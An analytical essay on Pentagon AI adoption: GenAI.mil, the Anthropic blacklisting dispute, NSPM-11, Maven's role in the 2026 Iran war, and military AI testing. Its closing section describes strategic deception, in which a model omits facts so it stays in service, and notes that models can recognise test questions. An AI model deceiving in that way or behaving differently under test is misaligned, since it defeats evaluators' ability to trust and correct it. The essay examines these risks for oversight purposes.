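The Pentagon's announcements have sometimes confused the reliability of the platform with the reliability of its answers. In February it called GenAI.mil "the trusted AI platform across the Department" and cited its robust infrastructure and 100 percent uptime as evidence, meaning that the site had never gone down. Uptime is useful, but it doesn't show that the answers are accurate.

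The Pentagon's December claim about Google Search does at least concern accuracy, since models tend to fabricate less when they use retrieved pages. But the Pentagon said the search would "ensure" reliable outputs without publishing a measurement. The claim is especially weak for questions about an adversary, because the adversary writes some of the web pages. If its defense ministry announces a routine exercise, a model may report the announcement accurately and still mislead the reader about why the trains came.

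Security approval gives some protection against wrong assessments by reducing the danger of tampering. An intruder who could edit the documents GenAI.mil draws on, or the model's instructions, could mislead thousands of users at once, and the NSA's search for vulnerabilities makes such an intrusion harder. Keeping prompts inside the government's environment also stops a foreign intelligence service from learning what American officials are worried about. Approval offers much less protection against unintentional errors or bias the model learned in training, because both can occur on a perfectly secure network.

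The Pentagon has a separate office for some of these concerns, but it has been understaffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) summarized an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The division in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026. As of April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI strategy were incomplete. A council meant to help the services share their experience did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they faced in that period.

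Defenders of the present arrangement reply that users are responsible for checking whether the output is true. Lopez (2025) noted in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* that GenAI.mil reminds people to double-check everything it gives them. Michael acknowledged "risk in everything" but said that the platform had clear policies and guardrails, and compared it to a web browser. People can misuse a browser too, and the department handles that with rules about conduct.

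There are good reasons to leave judgments about accuracy to users rather than to the officials who approve a model for a network. Nobody expects the official who approves a browser to vouch for every page it can open. A security engineer can't know why an army has moved sixty vehicles, and a general certificate of accuracy would mean little because a model might summarize contracts well but judge foreign leaders badly. The person asking the question usually knows the most about the subject and the consequences of a mistake.

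A browser, however, shows who published a page, so a reader can distrust a hostile ministry's website. A language model may blend that website with a newspaper report and a think-tank paper into one confidently worded paragraph. Links to the sources help if the user opens them. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, suggested that with three models people could get "a first, second and third opinion". Comparing their answers may expose a mistake that only one model makes, but their agreement would not be independent confirmation.

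The reply also works only if users have time to check. Michael praised the platform for drafting in five hours a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Some of the 195 hours saved would have gone to typing and formatting, but others would have gone to reading the source papers and noticing where they disagreed. A user who double-checked everything would have to put many of those hours back. Glassman said that the department had lost "really, really good people" to a resignation program and that the remaining staff were "pressurized to use" the new tools, so the employees responsible for checking had less time to do it.

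Training could help users judge which answers need the most care. Michael said in June that 50,000 people had signed up for training and that there was a waiting list. That is about 3 percent of the users he claimed, though others may have taken the online courses. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine of "a risk of overconfidence" in systems that can be quite unreliable.

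Glassman said his short-staffed team used GenAI.mil to finish a report for Congress in about a week, and told him it was the best one they had written in five years. He did not say which report it was, and it may not have concerned a foreign threat, although the Pentagon's yearly reports to Congress include one on China's military power. The team saw the platform's reminder to double-check its answers, but the members of Congress who received the report would not have had that warning unless someone told them how the text was written.

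## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the 2026 presidential memorandum

Anthropic was the first advanced AI company to have its tools in agencies doing classified work, but the Pentagon left the company out of its May 2026 agreements for classified networks. The US government had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024, according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline reprinted as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his department six months to stop using Claude. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and military staff kept using Claude during the war. The Pentagon first confirmed on October 5 that it had stopped.

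The Pentagon and Anthropic argued over terms of use and said little about how well Claude assessed foreign armies. In June, during the dispute, President Trump signed a memorandum that wrote much of the Pentagon's position into policy for all the national-security agencies.

### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring Claude's use in mass surveillance of US citizens and in fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person choosing the target. The Pentagon rejected the terms and said defense software must be available for "all lawful purposes".

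These positions overlap, since the law already forbids some surveillance of Americans. They differ on lawful uses that Anthropic would still object to, so in practice the two sides were arguing over whether a supplier could refuse a use that government lawyers had approved. For example, an agency might buy location records that a company sells openly and use a model to identify which of several million people had attended a protest. If government lawyers approved, the Pentagon's wording would allow this, but Anthropic's might not.

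The Pentagon told the courts that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions two incidents in the evidence. Researchers at a government agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had said that its terms of use ruled out a military operation under consideration. Another firm's summary, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

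This argument is strongest for weapons and live operations. An analyst writing about the railway clerk's sixty vehicles usually has more time. If a model refuses to help, she will notice and can read the reports herself or try another model, but a fluent wrong answer would not alert her to the error.

Some refusals may be useful. If a model replies that the evidence cannot show why the trains came, that is the answer that best fits the analytic standards, but an impatient user may think the model is being uncooperative. The law firms' summaries do not explain why Claude refused the researchers. A supplier that wanted to avoid what happened to Anthropic might train its model to refuse less often, and the model could then also say less often that it doesn't know.

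### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk when he could have let the contract end and bought from another company. The designation allows the government to exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. The BBC noted that such designations typically apply to companies from countries that threaten the United States. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3 under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a separate court.

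| | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | August 27, for Anthropic | September 25, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Law | A defense procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether the supplier must mean harm | Yes | No |
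| Why the Pentagon acted | To retaliate for Anthropic's public statements | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Effect | A permanent injunction against this designation | The Pentagon may keep excluding Anthropic |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* traces the opposite results mainly to the wording of the two laws. The appeals court did not dispute the California judge's view that the first law required a bad motive and that Anthropic had none, but it held that the second law was broader. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent. The majority found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires before an exclusion, but called the error harmless.

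By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version of Claude at issue, after deployment. The majority still found a risk because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

That reasoning applies to more than refusals. If a company's training can determine what a model declines to do, it can also affect how the model describes China or Iran, even if nobody at the company intends it. OpenAI, Google and xAI train their models too, so switching from Claude to one of theirs would only replace Anthropic's influence with another company's.

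Both orders remain in effect (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*), and the one Anthropic lost is enough to keep it out of Pentagon work. In October the company asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, supported the request and said that Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with Trump took the Pentagon's side and cited Anthropic's statements about the threats from advanced AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

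On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

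The administration has not been united either. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described a September disagreement between the Pentagon and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Trump met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, twice in the week before the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude.

### Seven months to remove one model

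Hegseth's six-month period ended in late August. On September 10 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. He said everything on Maven, the military's main system for organizing intelligence, had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of September. The Pentagon confirmed the move on October 5, 220 days after Hegseth's order.

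The BBC's sources, who included former defense officials and contractors who specialize in AI, gave a different account of the final weeks. Several said that Claude was still widely used, and that as recently as the week before the announcement staff were using it for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. They also said it was embedded in Maven. Michael may have been talking about the main Maven contracts while some offices kept older tools, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

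Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay shows such systems "are not just plug and play". Integration was a cause, but probably not the only one. The Pentagon announced its agreements with other companies for classified networks nine weeks after Hegseth's order, and officials still had to authorize each system. The country was also at war, which is a bad time to replace a familiar tool. A former senior defense official recalled worries about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other suppliers. The Pentagon has not explained why it missed the deadline.

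The delay is good evidence of technical dependence, since it shows that removing Claude took a lot of work. It is weaker evidence of reliance, which heavy use alone does not prove. Descriptions of what staff used Claude for are better evidence of that. The BBC's sources called it critical for sorting vast quantities of information, and nobody can fully check a sorting tool without reading everything it set aside. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of the same reporting, adds that the language models in Maven helped prepare one-page reports for superiors. Those superiors could not easily have seen what a model had left out.

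Pentagon staff also kept using Claude for months after the defense secretary labelled Anthropic a security risk. They may have valued Claude highly, or they may have had no replacement yet.

Replacing a model can mislead readers even if the change goes smoothly. Suppose an agency reports every month on how likely the clerk's army is to attack, and an analyst bases the estimate on a model's reading of incoming reports. In September the old model estimates the chance at 35 percent, which the analytic standards call "unlikely". In October the new model estimates it at 60 percent, or "likely", from much the same reports. A leader who compares the two assessments will think the adversary has become more dangerous, although only the model has changed.

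An agency can catch this by running both models on the same old reports before it switches, and by telling readers the date of the change. A fixed deadline for removing a supplier leaves less time for both precautions. Michael described how the replacements were doing in terms of what users liked, saying that people on Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok "way faster than both of them". But an analyst could prefer a model because it gives firmer answers, and those answers might be worse.

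Michael also said that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single model, whoever made it, because its maker might have fallen behind competitors. Using several suppliers would also leave the Pentagon with other models if it lost access to one.

### What NSPM-11 requires

Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and every other agency with a national-security role. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

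The policy has four pillars. Under "adoption", agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models available to staff "without delay". Under "adaptation", they must draw on commercial and open-source systems from many suppliers, and may build their own where commercial ones are unsuitable. "Assurance" covers whether the systems work properly and who controls them. "Accountability" forbids agencies to use AI for censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias or conducting unlawful surveillance, and it keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance.

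The first pillar responds to a real gap between government systems and commercial AI. An official at the September conference where Michael spoke told Vincent that he paid for Claude at home, where he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Such a gap tempts people to do government work on private accounts, which would be worse for security than a faster approval process.

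The assurance pillar requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the memorandum defines each of the four words.

| Term | Definition, in short | Difficulty for threat assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Somebody has to decide what "as required" means |
| Robustness | It maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended use | A new crisis may resemble none of the tests |
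| Steerability | People can shape its internal behavior towards a set of objectives | An official could steer it towards a preferred conclusion |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and results and correct it | Nobody may know for years that a judgement was wrong |

The definitions do not mention truth or accuracy. The word "required" lets an agency set its own accuracy requirement, for instance that a summary add nothing to the report it summarizes. If the agency requires only that the summary arrive within 90 seconds, an inaccurate model that is fast enough meets the definition.

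A manager could steer a model to list more alternative explanations, which would help analysis, or to take a harder line on a particular country, which would harm it. The ban on ideological bias ought to rule out the second use, but the memorandum does not define bias, and the officials who would have to recognize it may have the same bias.

Controllability depends on people monitoring a system once it is in use. For its October report on the Pentagon, the Government Accountability Office also surveyed ten officials building AI tools. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Those projects included tools for processing surveillance and tactical decisions.

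### Who may change a model

The same pillar requires agencies to use "contractual clauses or other means" to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or can "materially modify" one without the government's knowledge and approval.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, gives a mixed assessment of the memorandum. According to a summary by Fudan University, the paper links the clause directly to the dispute with Anthropic and describes it as an attempt to limit suppliers' freedom to interrupt or alter their models during national-security missions.

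The clause concerns what a supplier can do, which is a stricter test than what it has promised. A company that runs a model on its own computers can always switch it off, even if the contract forbids it. To remove that ability, an agency would need its own copy on machines the company cannot reach. ClaudeGov may already be close to this, since the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. But the clause does not cover training before delivery, and the D.C. Circuit relied partly on that training when it found a risk.

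The clause would protect threat assessments from some kinds of tampering. Neither a supplier nor an intruder in its offices could secretly change how a model writes about a foreign government. Reviewers could also repeat an analyst's question on the same version of the model.

However, a frozen model keeps its faults. If the supplier discovers that the model confuses two types of missile, correcting it is probably a material change, although the memorandum does not define the term. Analysts would keep getting the wrong answer until officials approved the new version. Approving every update quickly would solve that problem but leave little time to check each one for new mistakes. The memorandum calls for agencies both to field the newest models without delay and to control changes to them, and it does not explain which takes priority.

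### Ending contracts, and the deadlines

As far as the law allows, agency heads must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The requirement extends to subcontractors. An agency can grant a waiver of up to a year for reasons such as an urgent operation or testing, and its head must report the waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

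In its client advisory *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the pillars to become contract requirements. A supplier would then have strong reasons to avoid displeasing the officials who interpret them. It might respond faster to complaints about faulty output. But if officials called an unwelcome judgement about an adversary biased, the supplier might also find it safer to adjust the model than to defend the judgement. No public evidence suggests that this has happened.

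The memorandum came with two sets of deadlines. By September 3, 90 days after signing, the government had to produce:

- an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons;
- a policy for governing AI in national security systems;
- a classified annex on sensitive issues;
- a plan for computing power, which should include a range for testing AI.

The agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to start sharing data and models with one another and to revise their purchasing processes so that they could quickly bring in new models from several suppliers. They also had to write a joint strategy for managing AI risks, develop a training curriculum and submit standard methods for testing AI.

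As of late November, the press does not seem to have reported a revised Directive 3000.09. That is weak evidence about the other documents, because the annex is classified and White House officials review the testing methods before publication. The governance policy matters most to readers of intelligence because it could contain the rules on how agencies use AI in their analysis.

### The lost rule on warning readers

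NSPM-11 revoked National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, and its "associated guidance". That guidance presumably includes the framework that accompanied the 2024 memorandum. Among other things, the framework prohibited agencies from distributing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers of that fact.

The rule was narrow, because an agency could argue that analysis no longer rested "solely" on AI once an officer had rewritten a few sentences. It was still in force in April 2026, when the CIA's deputy director announced that the agency had used AI to produce a report. Readers of that report should have received a warning if the AI worked as autonomously as some journalists wrote, but the rule may not have applied if officers contributed some of the analysis.

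The public text of NSPM-11 does not require any such warning. Its accountability pillar makes agency heads answerable for lawful use, but this does not show a president reading a one-page article who or what wrote it. A successor to the rule could be in the new governance policy, the classified annex or an agency's own regulations. Directive 203 still applies, but it does not explicitly address technology, so an analyst might comply with it without mentioning that a model was used.

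A September 2026 directive from the Department of Homeland Security contains prohibitions, but the department can waive them. If an agency could similarly waive a rule on warnings, the rule would help readers only if someone also told them about the waiver.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected to the memorandum on other grounds, writing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The memorandum's accountability pillar does rule out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but this protects people only as far as existing law does, which is the same limit the Pentagon wanted in its contract with Anthropic. Privacy rules also affect threat assessment less than the warning rule did, because they limit what agencies may collect and do not help a leader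 judge a conclusion.

### What a contract can settle

An agency could get every term the Pentagon asked for and still get an incomplete answer from its model. The model could be available for all lawful purposes, protected from changes by any supplier, and on the same version since spring. When an analyst asks why the sixty vehicles have come to the border, it could answer that an attack is likely and leave out the return booking for the flatcars. The supplier would have broken no term of the contract, and the model may well make the same omission tomorrow because nobody has changed it.

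Better contracts could cover some of what these terms leave out. An agency could require suppliers to disclose known faults and explain how each new version differs from the last. It could also set a measurable limit on errors, for example that no more than one summary in a hundred may add a claim missing from the original report. Staff could check this by comparing a sample of summaries with the original reports.

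Such a term is much harder to write for judgements about intentions. Few past crises have well-documented decisions, and many of those crises appear in models' training data, so a model might reproduce the known outcome instead of inferring it. An agency that buys a model for this purpose will have to assess the model's answers itself, however detailed the contract is.

The Pentagon has stricter rules for computer code. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction that took effect on September 8 treats AI-written code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any change AI makes to functions critical for safety or security, and each project must record which models and versions it used. The instruction covers only software, but if an intelligence agency took the same approach to analysis, it would treat a model's paragraph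 about an adversary as unverified until a person had checked it against the reports, and it would record which version wrote it.

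## The Maven system in the 2026 war with Iran

The Maven Smart System is software that brings satellite images, video and intelligence reports together on one screen. Military staff use it to find targets, weigh ways of attacking them and track the results. The United States relied on it in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Senior officials have since called it a great success, mostly praising how quickly it helped them find targets. Predicting whether an adversary will attack is a different task, and Maven's record in the war is weak evidence that an AI system can do it.

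### How Maven finds an object

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to targeting and logistics, according to Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), an interview with a journalist who wrote a book about the program. The Government Accountability Office's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes how the software detects and identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to "abnormal or significant activity" almost as it happens.

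*From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman 2026) explains how this kind of detection works. Developers train a model on images and a fixed list of labels, such as jeep, truck, tank or none of these. The model then scores how well a new image fits a label, and the system acts if the score passes a threshold that somebody has to choose. With a low threshold, the software will mark nearly every tank near the railway clerk's border town but also some tractors. Raising the threshold removes the tractors from the map, along with a few tanks.

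Palantir, the main software contractor, combines these detections with other intelligence in a single interface, according to ExecutiveGov. Language models were added later. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*, a second-hand account from early in the war, claimed that Anthropic's Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and assessed the effects of strikes. The Pentagon has since replaced Claude with other companies' models.

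Staff also built new tools inside Maven during the campaign. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) summarizes a DefenseScoop interview with an official at US Transportation Command. One tool collected State Department cables and summarized those likely to affect the command's work, for example by restricting its use of foreign bases or airspace. Another gave the commander a summary of the past day in about 15 seconds, which used to take four to five people hours. Nobody has independently confirmed these figures. But the cable tool shows that Maven's users were no longer only looking for objects, since a cable about airspace may concern what a foreign government is likely to decide.

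### What officials said about the campaign

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports the fullest public claims about Maven, which two Pentagon officials made at a conference on September 22. James Mazol, the deputy research chief, said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 after the war began. Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

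Earlier that month, Stanley had attributed some of the speed to faster delivery of satellite images. Commanders used to wait hours for new images, he said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), and now receive them within minutes with the detected targets marked. He argued that the old way was the "most risky course of action". His argument is strong for mobile missile launchers, which may have driven away by the time a slower system finds them.

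Other officials described a larger role. They said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Ranking one launcher above another takes more than recognizing them in pictures. The ranking may depend on what Iran's commanders plan to do with each launcher, so it can contain an unstated judgement about their intentions.

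These statements are good evidence of heavy use and speed but poor evidence of accuracy, because in Harper's account neither official said how many targets were misidentified. Even if the military had identified 99 percent of the 13,000 targets correctly, it would have been wrong about 130. The findings of the Department of War inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* are classified, as is its one recommendation, which remains open.

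In March, while the campaign was still going on, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a formal program by the end of the fiscal year. The main obstacle to further growth is computing power, which Mazol called "one of our biggest challenges." He said the department could not use commercial data centers to train models on classified data, and he wants Congress to pay for government-owned centers under a program called AI Arsenal. A shortage could also affect how carefully people check results, because running a second model over the same images, or the same model on older reports, uses capacity that another command may be waiting for.

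### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. The school stood next to a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) reports that at least 175 people died, most of them children. It cites the investigative group Bellingcat, which concluded from video and satellite images that an American Tomahawk missile had hit the area. In *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, Airwars, which recorded the victims' names and ages, puts the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100.

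American investigators reached a similar conclusion about responsibility, according to US officials quoted by the New York Times. In the newspaper's account of the internal inquiry, as summarized by the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, outdated data led the military to identify the school as part of a base. Al Jazeera compared satellite images spanning more than a decade and found that the school had been clearly separate from the military site for at least ten years. Its investigators also asked whether the attack was deliberate but did not establish that it was.

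Early accounts differed. In a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) on March 11, one person said the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. A second mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether US forces had hit the school by mistake. Israel said it had no role in the strike.

Officials said little in public about the strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reporters that the Pentagon was investigating and that "we, of course, never target civilian targets". The Independent's *Bombing of girls’ school in Iran that killed more than 150* reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, declined to comment during the inquiry. On July 1, more than 120 days after the strike, AP (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally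 released the findings.

AI's role in the strike is much less certain than American responsibility for it. US officials confirmed that AI helped analysts identify possible targets in the campaign. Early reports suggested that a chatbot had helped select this target, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* later concluded that a chatbot apparently had no decisive role. The internal inquiry reportedly denied that the technology caused the mistake. Air Force Times cited former military officials who blamed people, particularly for feeding Maven old, human-maintained data.

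That is the best-supported explanation so far, although the military has not published its evidence and has an interest in defending a system it is expanding. It also does not fully explain Maven's role. If the system held an old record, it may have displayed the school among the day's targets without showing that the record was ten years out of date. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on protecting civilians, said in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* that nobody had checked whether the building was still a military target or had civilians inside. Analysts could have made the same mistake with a paper list, but with hundreds of targets a day, they would have had little time to notice it.

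The strike also shows a limit of a common measure of success, whether the weapon hits its target. For a drone that locks onto part of an image and steers towards it, Grossman and Goldman write, "the measure is whether the tank is hit." A Ukrainian drone maker with no inside knowledge of the Minab strike told Military Times, in the article that Air Force Times carried, that the missile almost certainly went to the coordinates it had been given. If so, every system from the map to the missile may have worked, and the strike would count as a success by this measure even though people were wrong about what the building was for.

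### The auditors' ten projects

The Government Accountability Office's October report gives an outside view of how the Pentagon builds such tools, but it does not cover how they performed against Iran. The office asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) notes that the survey ended in August 2025, six months before the war, and that the auditors warned against generalizing from ten cases. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026.

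Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the tool in operations. This is partly reassuring, because a team that has found a risk can address it, and the other four teams may not have looked as hard. Four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that those principles come from a memo and are not binding.

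The projects listed in Argumenty i Fakty, a Russian newspaper, suggest that the Pentagon's ambitions go beyond recognizing objects. The Army wants sensors that spot enemy drones, and the Navy wants unmanned vessels that recognize targets. But the Marine Corps is testing a network of AI agents to help small units make decisions when they lose contact with headquarters. The Space Force wants help telling disguised weapons from ordinary debris in orbit. That last task falls between detecting objects and judging intentions, because a disguised weapon is built to look harmless.

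Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that service members need to recognize when they should not delegate a decision to a machine. A user who has watched Maven correctly find hundreds of vehicles may have trouble recognizing this if the same screen shows a language model's paragraph about the enemy's plans.

### Why success at finding objects does not carry over

There is a reasonable argument for extending some trust from detecting objects to judging intentions. Judgements about intentions depend on observations, and a system that finds more vehicles, sooner, gives an analyst better material. If Maven detected field hospitals going up beside the sixty armored vehicles at the border, it would have found one of the signs that distinguish an attack from an exercise. That observation would be valuable, but the analyst would still have to work out what it meant.

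The two tasks also differ in how much people can learn from their mistakes.

| | Finding an object | Judging an intention |
|---|---|---|
| How often feedback comes | Potentially after every strike or second image | A few times in a crisis, and often never |
| How soon it comes | Minutes to days | Months or years, if records or witnesses emerge |
| What the feedback shows | Whether the object was there | What the adversary did, which may differ from what it had planned |
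| How the adversary can mislead | Decoys and camouflage, which another sensor may expose | Real troop movements, planted messages or silence |

The difference in frequency affects how precisely people can measure a model's accuracy. Suppose people check 1,000 of a model's detections and find 950 correct. Its true accuracy on similar images is very probably between about 93 and 96 percent. If a model has instead answered ten yes-or-no questions about whether an adversary would attack, and got eight right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent, or from worse than a coin toss to nearly perfect. Even that range assumes that the ten crises were unrelated and that somebody knows the right answer to each question.

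Grossman and Goldman attribute the success of models that write computer code partly to the huge amount of code online and partly to the ease of checking whether an answer is correct. They call the lack of high-quality data on warfare a fundamental limitation. Secret decisions to attack are even rarer than battles, so there is less data on them.

War can also destroy the feedback on judgments about an enemy's intent. A strike on an Iranian launcher may confirm that the launcher was there, but nobody will learn whether its crew had orders to fire. Stanley's 13,000 targets could therefore have produced thousands of lessons about recognizing equipment but almost none about what Iran's leaders intended to do with it.

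An adversary can exploit the difference, because it needs a convincing decoy to fool a detector but can use real tanks to mislead someone about its intentions. If the clerk's army sends sixty vehicles to the border every autumn and brings them home after twelve days, software that looks for abnormal activity will learn to treat the movement as normal. When the army does attack, the software could detect every vehicle correctly and still give no warning.

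Human analysts face the same poor feedback, so they may not judge intentions better than a model does. Maven's success in Iran cannot show how well either judges them. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy made "objectivity" a main criterion for buying a model, but counting destroyed launchers will not measure whether a model is objective about Iran's leaders.

### The Chinese ship

An incident from the same war shows the risk of acting on a chatbot's conclusion. On September 18, CNN reported that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN's story relied on four anonymous sources and that Central Command did not immediately respond. There is no public evidence that Maven was involved.

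According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined published material with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. CNN's sources did not know whether the chatbot was a government tool or a commercial one.

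Commanders treated the report as accurate. Aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had produced its contents and called off the operation, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

The false claim was about the ship's cargo, which someone could in principle inspect. But the most direct way to do so was to board the ship, which might have started a conflict with China. The claim could also affect judgments about China's intentions. In the middle of a war over Iran's nuclear program, a commander could easily infer that China was helping Iran build a bomb, although CNN did not say where the ship was going.

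The standard format probably made the mistake harder to see. A commander might have asked where a chatbot's answer came from, but this one looked like any other intelligence report. Officials found the error by tracing how the analyst had produced the report. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common rules for catching them.

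## What defense testing checks: accuracy, robustness and strategic deception

Before US forces depend on a new system, the Pentagon checks whether it performs as required, a process called testing and evaluation. Its detailed published rules for AI mostly cover whether a system recognizes the right objects and whether an enemy can tamper with it. Neither the test office's main manual on AI nor NSPM-11, the memorandum President Trump signed in June 2026, sets out a test for strategic deception, in which a model gives false or selective output to achieve a goal.

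Suppose a language model summarizes the railway clerk's note and leaves out the return booking for the flatcars. This is an error if the model lost the detail in a long document, but it counts as deception if the model drops such details whenever its instructions suggest that alarming summaries will keep it in service, because the omission then serves a goal. The summary is the same in both cases, so testers cannot distinguish error from deception using a single output.

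### The test office's manual

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an independent office that checks whether weapons and other military systems work in realistic conditions. Its rules for AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024), took effect in December 2024. They did not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, or to systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred outputs. Developers commonly train language models that way, so both exclusions covered them. The office promised to extend the rules once test procedures for these systems had matured.

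The manual is still worth knowing because it shows what the Pentagon means by a thorough test. Testers measure accuracy, precision and recall. Suppose software examines 10,000 images, 100 of which show a tank. A program that always answers "no tank" is 99 percent accurate but useless. Its recall, the share of real tanks it finds, is zero. Precision is the share of a program's "tank" labels that are correct. If better software labels 90 images as tanks and 81 of those labels are correct, its precision is 90 percent and its recall is 81 percent.

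An agency could adapt these measures to summaries. Precision would be the share of a summary's claims that the original reports support, and recall would be the share of the important facts that the summary includes. A summary that omits the flatcars could have perfect precision and still mislead. To measure recall, someone would first have to decide which facts are important, and an analyst who expects a war might leave the flatcars off that list too.

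The manual also requires a set of test data that the developers never see, so that they can't tune a system to the test. The set is supposed to grow and to include conditions missing from the training data. But a language model can still detect that a question looks like a test, even if it has never seen that question before.

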